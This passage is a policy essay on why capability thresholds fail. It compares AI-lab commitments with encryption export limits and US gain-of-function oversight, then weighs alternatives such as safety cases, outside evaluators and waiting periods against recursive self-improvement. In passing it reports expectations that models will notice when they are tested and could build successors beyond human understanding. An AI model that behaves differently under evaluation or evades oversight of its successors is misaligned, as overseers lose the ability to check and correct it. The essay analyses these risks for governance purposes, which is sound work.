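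Cheaper computing did matter in another way, because it made short keys useless to customers. The government then had to choose between a limit that protected its intelligence gathering and one that let American companies sell a useful product. No limit could do both for long, and the government eventually chose sales and the buyers' security.

A threshold can move under commercial pressure even when everyone can measure exactly where it is, which weakens the hope that better tests alone would make AI thresholds hold. Exactness still made a difference. Nobody could pass off a 56-bit product as a 40-bit one, and the general limit stayed at 40 bits from July 1992 to December 1996, including about sixteen months after Doligez broke a 40-bit key. When the government relaxed the limit, it had to publish a rule with a date and a new number.

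### Failure or delay

Whether the controls failed depends on what their defenders wanted. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption for most of the 1990s, but their defenders gave up the limit without getting key recovery.

The National Research Council's committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption abroad. It reasoned that American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, that the controls clearly limited what they could sell, and that few foreign companies offered encryption built into ordinary programs. Anyone with some skill could download a strong encryption program from the internet, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software. The controls also slowed the spread of encryption in the United States. Netscape limited the downloadable version of its browser to exportable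 strength because foreigners could download it too, and far more Americans used that version than the stronger one sold in shops.

The committee did not attribute all of the delay to the controls. Encryption was also rare in the United States, where nobody restricted its sale, so much of the delay may have come from a lack of interest. The controls also had little effect on the most important targets, since major powers designed their own ciphers. The delay mainly affected businesses and private citizens, who were easier to spy on as a result. Officials who expected to lose in the long run could reasonably consider a delay of several years worthwhile.

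### The weak keys that stayed behind

The controls did damage long after the government relaxed them. Programmers had built weak "export" modes into the software that secures web traffic so that it could serve both American and foreign customers. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method. Many servers kept accepting the export modes for more than a decade after anyone needed them, because removing old options can break connections with old software.

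In 2015, researchers published two attacks that exploited this, FREAK and Logjam. In both, an attacker who controlled part of the network between browser and server altered the browser's opening message to request an export mode. The server replied with a 512-bit public key or 512-bit numbers for a key exchange, the maximum size under the 1992 agreement. FREAK relied on a bug that led some browsers to accept a weak key they had not requested. Logjam relied on a flaw in the protocol, which gave the browser no way to tell that the server had selected an export mode. The attacker could then break the 512-bit numbers and read or alter the traffic. The NSA's website was among those exposed to FREAK.

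The controls harmed people they were never meant to affect, years after the benefit had ended. A safeguard that works by weakening a product needs a plan for removing the weakness afterwards.

### Limits on exported computers

The United States also limited the speed of computers that companies could export, and the main problem with this limit was how quickly the technology advanced. William Perry, then deputy secretary of defence, said in 1993 that it would be "impractical" to control computers that were likely to be available in ordinary shops, however much the government wanted to. He thought the government could no longer set the standards for computers and had to adapt to the commercial industry's.

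It repeatedly raised the limit above which sales to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China required a licence, from 7,000 million theoretical operations per second in 1996 to 12,300 million in 1999 and 190,000 million in 2002. The limit rose 27-fold in six years, whereas doubling every 18 months would have raised it 16-fold. A fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary office machines and overwhelmed officials with applications for harmless sales.

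A computer's speed was also a poor guide to what its buyer could do. EE Times' *Vienna agreement loosens some exports* quotes William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls: "the secret here is the chips, not the box". The government had lifted controls on fairly fast chips years earlier, and buyers could link several boards or machines to match the power of a faster one. Training-compute thresholds in AI law could have a similar problem if developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

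Raising the computer limits eroded the controls less than raising the encryption limits did. A computer at the 1996 limit was advanced that year but ordinary by 2002, so raising the limit could keep the rule aimed at roughly the same buyers. Cheaper computing could not explain most of the increase in the encryption limits.

### How far the comparison goes

The government was much better placed to maintain the encryption limit than any AI company is to maintain its own threshold. It gained nothing directly from the sales, could prosecute companies that broke the rules, and could keep its reasons secret. Companies depended so much on its goodwill that some would criticise the system to the committee only in confidence, because they feared officials would hold it against their next application. Even so, the limit lasted less than eight years. An AI company that enforces its own threshold earns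 the money from sales itself and can change the rule at a board meeting, which suggests that its threshold would not last as long.

Encryption mainly protects people by keeping medical records, payments and business plans private, so civil liberties groups, banks and cryptographers wanted the limit raised for reasons unrelated to software companies' profits. The committee concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon has no comparable supporters, so a threshold for that ability may hold better than the 40-bit limit did. Hacking skill is closer to encryption, since defenders also use it to find and repair flaws, and they will have good reasons of their own to ask for the strongest model.

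Programmers choose a key's length before writing the software, so a company always knew in advance whether its product would cross the threshold. But an AI developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, when most of the money is already spent.

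## Gain-of-function oversight: a vague threshold with little commercial reward

United States oversight of dangerous pathogen research provides the opposite test. The threshold was vague because it depended on a judgement about what an experiment might produce, and the commercial reward was weak because researchers worked mainly for grants, publications and reputation. The grant behind the best-documented dispute was worth $3.7 million over several years, about what Anthropic took in every half hour in the summer of 2026. If thresholds fail mainly because of money, this one should have held better than the 40-bit limit on encryption keys. In practice, officials applied it to very few projects and changed the rules more often after accidents and scandals than after experimental findings.

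### What the rules covered

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes disease more readily, spreads more easily or infects more kinds of host. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, adds that scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. That description takes in a lot of ordinary microbiology, so the government has never tried to restrict all of it. Each policy singled out a narrower category:

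| Policy | What it covered | Who judged first |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | Work that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the airways | The funding agency, using the researcher's account |
| 2017 framework | Work that might reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen able to cause a pandemic | The funding agency's staff |
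| 2024 policy | Certain work on a list of agents, and work on any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | The researcher, then the institution |
| 2026 policy | Work on any biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | The researcher, then the institution |

All four policies depend on a forecast of what an experiment will produce. Experts can disagree in good faith about that forecast, and the person who knows most about the experiment is usually the one who wants to do it.

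### Ferrets, a moratorium and a funding pause

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid for both projects. The public argument about whether the work was too dangerous began only when the papers were ready to publish. In December 2011, a federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers came out that year.

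In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days, and the pause ended up lasting a year. This is the closest scientific equivalent to a pause by AI companies, and the researchers seem to have kept to it. They had no customers to lose, and the field was small enough for the leading laboratories to sign together, so none had to fear that a rival would use the time to get ahead. But the researchers were responding to one alarming result and had not committed beforehand to stop at a particular level of danger. They also decided for themselves when to resume, though those in the United States had to wait for the government to finish new funding rules.

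The next pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but on 17 October the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

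Researchers could still study natural strains unless they had reason to expect the tests to make the strains more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH initially halted about twenty projects, then let roughly half continue, including some on MERS. Researchers badly needed an animal in which to test MERS treatments.

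The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, published its review framework. Under the framework, a panel of experts from different fields would weigh each proposal's risks and benefits against eight criteria. But the panel saw only the proposals that the funding agency sent it, and by early 2023 it had reviewed three projects.

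Three is a small number, but it doesn't prove that the framework failed. Few researchers may have proposed such work, or the prospect of a review may have put others off. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in January 2023 that unclear policy might let relevant research go ahead without appropriate oversight. One grant shows how a project could come close to the threshold several times without ever reaching the panel.

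### The tenfold limit

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In May 2014, NIH's institute for infectious diseases gave it a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which did the laboratory experiments. In May 2016, EcoHealth reported that it planned to work with hybrids of SARS-like viruses, and the NIH institute asked whether the funding pause applied.

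EcoHealth replied that the pause did not apply. In a 2024 staff report, House Oversight Democrats accepted one of its arguments as reasonable, that the pause named SARS and not SARS-like viruses. They were less persuaded by EcoHealth's statement that the parent virus had never been shown to infect people, because the same letter cited a paper that had concluded it probably could. EcoHealth also left out an earlier experiment on one of the viruses it planned to use. Whether that virus looked more dangerous than SARS depended on which strain of SARS it was compared with. The institute used the strain that made it look less dangerous, for the defensible reason that natural SARS does not make mice ill, and decided that the pause did not apply.

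EcoHealth had also offered to stop work on any hybrid virus that grew much better than expected and to tell the institute. The institute wrote this into the grant and set the limit at "one log", or ten times the parent virus's growth. In 2018 the institute checked the grant against the new review framework, again decided that the work was not covered, and kept a version of the condition. EcoHealth now had to notify the institute immediately, and the HHS panel might then have to review any further work.

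The condition was a small if-then commitment with a numerical threshold. It was well designed in that it addressed the main weakness of reviewing research in advance, which is that nobody yet knows the result. It also did not require anyone to agree on what "dangerous" meant.

In one experiment on mice, the hybrid virus reached a level 1,000 to 10,000 times that of the parent virus, according to PolitiFact. That is 100 to 1,000 times the limit. Some of the mice became sicker than those given the parent. In a letter to Congress, NIH (2021) called this "an unexpected result" and said that EcoHealth had failed to report it right away.

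NIH learned of the result from EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant. The report was due at the end of September 2019. NIH's rules gave it 30 days to follow up on a late report, but it waited until 23 July 2021. EcoHealth sent the report eleven days later, on 3 August.

The fullest account of the dispute is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit with replies from both sides. EcoHealth disagreed with NIH on almost every point:

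| Question | EcoHealth's answer | The answer from NIH or other investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Did the virus exceed the limit? | No. The test counted genetic material, some of it from dead virus. The difference had gone by the end of the experiment, and there were few mice. | Yes, according to NIH's review. The House Democrats add that the condition did not specify a method of measurement. |
| Did EcoHealth report the result? | Yes, in its fourth-year report in April 2018, which described the same experiment. | An annual report is not immediate notice, and NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. |
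| Why was the fifth-year report late? | NIH's online system locked EcoHealth out, and NIH did not return its calls. | NIH searched its electronic records and found no sign of a lockout. |

The inspector general did not judge the science but blamed both EcoHealth and NIH for the failure to notify. EcoHealth should have given separate notice, but NIH had never explained how to do so or how soon. EcoHealth denied that the grant document required immediate notice, though the inspector general found that requirement in the June 2018 version. Staff at the infectious disease institute later told congressional investigators that they understood "immediate" to mean one or two working days.

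On the question of measurement, EcoHealth's objections may be scientifically sound. Counting genetic material is a rough guide to how much live virus is present. But the House Democrats pointed out that if a grantee can escape a limit by calling its own measurements unreliable, it has a reason to choose unreliable measurements. They also found that EcoHealth's third-year report left out the parent virus's growth, so nobody could tell from it whether the hybrids had stayed within the limit. (They had, according to a paper that the Wuhan researchers published separately.)

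The original laboratory notebooks might have settled some of this, but they were in Wuhan. When NIH asked for them in November 2021, EcoHealth replied that it had no copies. NIH (2022) reminded it that the grant terms gave the government a right to see the notebooks, wherever they were. That right was of little use, because the Wuhan institute no longer had a reason to cooperate and did not hand them over. EcoHealth complained, with some justification, that NIH had ordered it to stop paying the institute 18 months before asking for the notebooks.

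HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024. The reasons included EcoHealth's failure to monitor virus growth adequately and to tell NIH when viruses seemed to exceed the limit, according to KTVZ's *US government suspends funding for virus research group at center of Covid-19*. Even then, the official memorandum said only that the experiment had "possibly" exceeded the limit, according to The Daily Signal's *In COVID-19 Oversight, House Republicans Deliver a Win for Accountability*. HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding in January 2025 (*Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*).

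This result was at least a hundred times the limit, whereas Anthropic's estimate of its own research speed-up was too close to call. The parties could still argue about the result because the condition didn't specify what to measure, at what point in the experiment, or how quickly to report it. An AI company that replaced "significantly help" with a number would have the same trouble unless it also specified these details.

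### From the 2024 policy to a funding ban

In May 2024, the White House issued a policy that combined several older sets of rules and covered more agents. Researchers would first assess their own work, their institutions would check the assessment, and the riskiest proposals would go to department-level review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, suspend work that might qualify, and replace the policy within 120 days.

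The replacement took more than ten months longer than that, with the White House science office approving it on 20 July 2026. In the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director described it as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Previous rules had required extra review of the riskiest work or paused its funding.

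The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. The government will not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". It may fund research that merely has the potential to achieve one, after a single independent body confirms that the work falls outside the ban. Research has that potential if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood".

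*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the government has moved from a limited list of pathogens to a judgement about consequences. This makes the definition vaguer, but enforcement is much stricter. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and each year the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements from those who answer no. If research under way may have entered the prohibited category, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This deadline removes the doubt over "immediately" that had caused so much trouble with EcoHealth. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

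In early December 2026, the transition was incomplete. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The suspensions ordered in 2025 continue until the guidance and the review system are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspensions cover 40 projects, about half connected with tuberculosis.

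### Too strict or too weak

Critics who find the new policy too strict can point to those tuberculosis projects. The disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of disaster the policy is meant to prevent. The government also halted some antibody research that had no direct connection to a pathogen. In comments that Huxiu republished from a Chinese science journal, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was intended to discourage all infectious disease research.

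The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that the policy's broad categories will make the country less able to deal with outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat illness. When NIH put the 2017 framework into practice, it accepted that this research was inherently risky, but that being unprepared for the next pandemic was risky too.

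Those who think oversight has been too weak cite the EcoHealth grant and also object to how officials used definitions. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, accused NIH's leaders of falsely denying that they had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *‘Bombshell’ NIH letter on bat coronavirus research reveals Fauci’s big lie*. NIH stood by its denial, and the health secretary, Xavier Becerra (2022), wrote to Congress that NIH had assured him it had never approved a grant for coronavirus research that would have made the viruses more transmissible or lethal for humans.

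The dispute arose partly because people meant different things by "gain of function". In the everyday sense, a hybrid virus that grows better and makes mice sicker has gained a function. The official category was narrower, and NIH had decided that the work fell outside it because the viruses "had not been shown to infect humans". NIH was treating a lack of evidence as a reason not to look further. The infectious disease institute's own procedure was for staff to "err on the side of inclusion", and the inspector general recommended checking whether they did. Anthropic and OpenAI have been stricter than NIH was on this point, adding safeguards against biological weapons when they could not rule out that their models were dangerous.

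Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long wanted tighter rules, said in the article Huxiu republished that the new policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Both are possible because the effect of a vague rule depends on who decides the doubtful cases and what they would lose by making a mistake. Before 2025, grantees and their funder decided these cases together and seldom lost anything by wrongly exempting a project, so they had reason to go ahead when in doubt. Under the new policy, a researcher could lose five years of federal funding for the same mistake, and so has reason to stop when in doubt, even if the work is fairly safe. Software companies reacted in the same way to the vague export rules for encryption above 40 bits. An AI company interpreting its own threshold is in the same position as NIH and its grantees before 2025, but with far more money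 at stake.

### How far the comparison goes

NIH funded EcoHealth and could withhold the money. Nobody has that power over AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers who mostly want the next model soon. This makes them more like privately funded laboratories, which have always been the main gap in gain-of-function oversight. The 2026 policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting it later. It acknowledges that stopping the research nationwide would need further legislation.

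NIH was still not a disinterested judge. It had chosen the research as worth doing, and a finding that the pause applied would have stopped a project it supported. EcoHealth also had a large financial stake, since government grants and contracts were a main source of its income and losing them threatened the whole organisation. Premise 5, that those who decide whether a threshold has been reached also stand to lose if it has, can apply wherever the people deciding want the work to continue, even without profits on the scale of the AI industry's.

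Reviewers of pathogen research can also change or refuse a plan before the work begins, while that is still easy. But advance review depends on an accurate forecast. NIH's reviewers did not expect what happened in the Wuhan experiment, and the condition they had added for that situation failed because nobody reported or checked the result in time. AI companies cannot forecast much from a training plan, so they depend even more on checks during the work.

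The clearest similarity is the timing of official action. The 2012 moratorium followed an outcry over the ferret experiments, and the 2014 pause followed accidents in unrelated laboratories. Covid-19 did more than any experimental result to bring attention to EcoHealth. NIH maintains that the viruses in the research were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have been its source. The House Democrats found no evidence to the contrary, though they noted that the Wuhan institute was still withholding its notebooks. Before the pandemic, NIH did not pursue the missing report for months. In April 2020, as suspicion of the Wuhan institute grew, it terminated the grant so hastily that it cited an invalid reason and did not mention EcoHealth's right to appeal. It had to reinstate the grant in July, then suspended it the same day.

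OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 was likewise mainly a response to the Hugging Face breach. An organisation that acts only after an incident loses the main advantage of a threshold, the chance to act before anyone is harmed.

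## Ways to set obligations that do not depend on one capability line

A rule can make a company act before an incident without anyone having to decide that a model has become dangerous. The duty can start on a date, at a level of revenue, or when a model finishes training. Alternatively, the rule can give the decision to an outsider, or make the developer prove that continuing is safe. Capability will rise in small steps under any of these rules, so premise 1 stands, but each rule weakens some of the other four:

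| Approach | No obvious place to stop (premise 2) | Reward for continuing (premise 3) | Inconclusive tests (premise 4) | Company judges itself (premise 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on a fixed calendar | Weakened | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slightly weakened |
| Compute and revenue lines | Weakened | Unchanged | Weakened | Weakened |
| Liability and other graduated duties | Weakened | Partly weakened | Partly weakened | Weakened |
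| Safety cases | Partly weakened | Unchanged | Weakened | Unchanged, unless an outsider judges the case |
| Findings by outsiders | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weakened |
| A wait for every new model | Weakened | Partly weakened | Weakened | Unchanged, unless a law imposes it |

### Reports on a calendar

Anthropic's RSP requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic had made no finding on automated research, but it had to publish an estimate of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR could then point out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

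A report does not oblige anyone to stop, and the company writes its own. Amodei wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in Anthropic's reports and model documentation, which run to hundreds of pages (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Reports also go out of date quickly. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's assessment of it appeared 113 days after that date. At the recent rate of one record on Epoch AI's index every seven weeks, two stronger models would have come out in that time.

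In November, Amodei proposed that the law require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. The requirement would cover models that never go on sale. A company would still have to decide which versions count as new models.

### Counting compute and revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's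 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and a code of practice describes how developers can comply.

Safety obligations could be tied to a company's revenue, which meets most of the conditions that make a speed limit work. Accountants can measure it, and a company preparing to sell shares doesn't want to understate it. Anthropic takes in $500 million in less than three days. But revenue is better at showing which companies can afford safeguards than which ones need them, and a well-funded lab with no products would escape the heaviest obligations.

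Compute is more closely tied to the danger, but the compute line is already a poor guide to which models are strongest. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Depending on how the state laws count later training, duties attached to individual models could miss some of the most capable ones. A fixed compute line for AI becomes too lax as algorithms improve, unlike export limits on computers, which became too strict as hardware improved. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model just under the line in two years could match one trained with nine times as much compute today.

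Lowering the line brings in smaller companies. Anthropic's draft for a federal law sets the line at 10²⁵ operations and counts later training as well as the original run. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called this regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company was using regulation to burden its rivals. InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026) reports his arguments that real frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, and that a start-up adapting a much smaller open-weight model would face the same fixed costs as a large company. McCandlish's disclosure undermines the first argument, at least for Anthropic. The second is fair, though a revenue condition like California's would spare most start-ups.

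These laws use compute and revenue to determine which companies they cover, but they still rely on each company's own thresholds and its judgment of what its models can do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its published framework, which is what Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The European code calls for developers to define levels of risk by capability.

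### Duties that grow with capability

A company has the strongest reason to skew an estimate when it is close to a threshold. Suppose a rule required a 30-day delay once AI had doubled the pace of a company's research. If a six-week delay costs Anthropic up to $4 billion, a 30-day delay would cost up to $2.9 billion at the same rate. Anthropic would avoid that entire cost if it estimated the speed-up at 1.97 times instead of 2.

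Now suppose the delay rose steadily, from nothing at the normal pace to 30 days at twice that pace and 60 days at three times. Arguing the speed-up down from 2 to 1.97 would then shorten the delay from 30 days to 29.1, a difference worth about $86 million. The tests would be no more accurate, but small errors would change the delay only slightly. Large errors would still matter, since METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's speed-up would mean a delay of anywhere from 9 to 60 days.

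Liability already works somewhat like this, since a company that causes more harm owes more compensation, and a court decides the amount. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. He also thinks liability is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

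Under a fault-based rule, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing for any harm it still causes, and a court has to decide how much care was reasonable. Bankruptcy also limits liability, because a company facing a catastrophe that would destroy it anyway has nothing more to lose in court. Liability deters best when the company would survive the accident. A 5 percent chance of causing $20 billion in damage should then count as an expected cost of $1 billion, provided courts can trace the damage to the model. Compulsory insurance would have a similar limit, since insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

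### Making the developer prove safety

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive test is not enough for the developer to continue. Anthropic's former requirement for an "affirmative case" was a limited version of this, and OpenAI has proposed structured safety documentation for its largest training runs. According to InfoQ, OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety requirements. Amodei's proposed law would go further by barring developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

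Nobody yet knows what a convincing safety case for a very capable model would contain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects today's main ways of checking a model's aims to become less reliable, and models to notice more often when they are being tested. A strict examiner might therefore reject every case, which would amount to a halt, while a lenient one would accept documents that proved little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, opposes for now using safety cases to set the pace of AI development.

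Frequent releases give an examiner more chances to accept an unsafe model. Suppose an examiner wrongly accepts one unsafe model in ten, and a developer submits seven unsafe models in a year. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. In practice, an examiner who catches a flaw will probably catch it again, which lowers the figure, but a missed flaw may go unnoticed in every later version.

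### Letting outsiders decide

Embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as an employee, check whether safety practices are adequate and whether staff follow them. Amodei models them on bank supervisors. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. But evaluators can only advise unless someone has the power to act on their findings.

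Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would have made that power hard to use. The draft appears in the left column below, as described by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The right column gives the principles that Amodei published six weeks later:

| | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | An unacceptable risk to the public |
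| Who can block it | The Commerce Department, if it persuades a federal court | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Who tests it | Evaluators who register but need no licence | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The October draft would have required the government to prove an imminent danger using the same inconclusive tests that companies have. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, also warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the section on state laws, and Amodei's principles are stricter than the draft on every point in the table. Lifland expects disputes over judgement calls under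 any process, but would still rather give the government power than trust companies with the decision.

The US government has already acted without a published threshold. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no specific details of the security concern (Reuters, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). Two days after the order, an official blamed it on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

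By July, the White House was choosing which organisations could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

Such orders avoid the conflict of interest in premise 5, and the June order took two leading models off the market. However, a company cannot plan for an unwritten rule, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it fairly. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when it received the order. Amodei may have had this in mind when he asked for a process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

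### Waiting before a model improves its successor

A pace limit restricts how fast a company can move from one capability level to the next. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could lengthen. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

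After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei described the wait as an experiment, and the company may lengthen it.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Unlike OpenAI's pauses in August and September, this delay was not a response to an incident. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

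A waiting period gives a company less reason to overlook a danger than a capability threshold does. Under a threshold, finding a danger brings costs that the company could otherwise avoid. A waiting period applies whether the new model is dangerous or harmless, so ignoring bad news does not shorten it. It also costs less than a halt, because researchers can keep using the previous model and the company can still sell the new one.

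The cost of one wait depends on how much better the new model is. If research proceeds at speed *a* with the old model and *b* with the new one, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by *w*(1 − *a*/*b*) days of work at the new speed:

| Research speed with the new model | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 60-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
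| 50% faster | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The same waiting period is therefore a heavier burden after a large improvement than after a small one, and no one has to measure the improvement.

The setbacks add up over several generations of models, because each model also arrives later than it otherwise would. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland, also using the project's modelling, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates share many assumptions, so their rough agreement is only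 weak evidence that they are right.

Lifland's modelling also suggests that the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is somewhat higher. Researchers keep improving their algorithms during the delay, so the next training run starts from a better method. The 14-day wait has attracted less attention, but it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

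### How the threshold comes back

Amodei's proposal applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's trial applies to one that advances the frontier. Both are capability thresholds, so someone has to decide whether a model meets them. A company could avoid the wait by splitting one advance into many small ones. If "significantly" meant at least 10 percent better than the previous model on an agreed score, seven successive improvements of 9 percent would produce a model 83 percent better than the original without triggering a wait.

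Comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period would largely close this gap. The second 9 percent improvement would bring the total to 19 percent and start a new waiting period. White recommends this remedy for the self-torturer.

A simpler rule would ban companies from using any model version less than 60 days old for capability research. Evaluators could check a version's age in the company's records without testing the model. Exempting small improvements creates the main loophole and helps companies little, since their researchers lose almost nothing by using a version that is nearly as good. Lifland's estimates are for a wait that covers every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption, so Amodei's wording would probably achieve less than he estimates.

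The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A model that looks for flaws in a training method may also find ways to make the method more efficient, and researchers will still know what it found during the two-week wait. But the stakes are much lower than in a dispute over the automated-research threshold under Anthropic's old pause commitment. A company that wrongly avoids one wait gains days or weeks of faster research, whereas a company that wrongly denied crossing the threshold could have avoided an indefinite halt.

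### A common measure and successive limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published two principles of its own. One calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold, which is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

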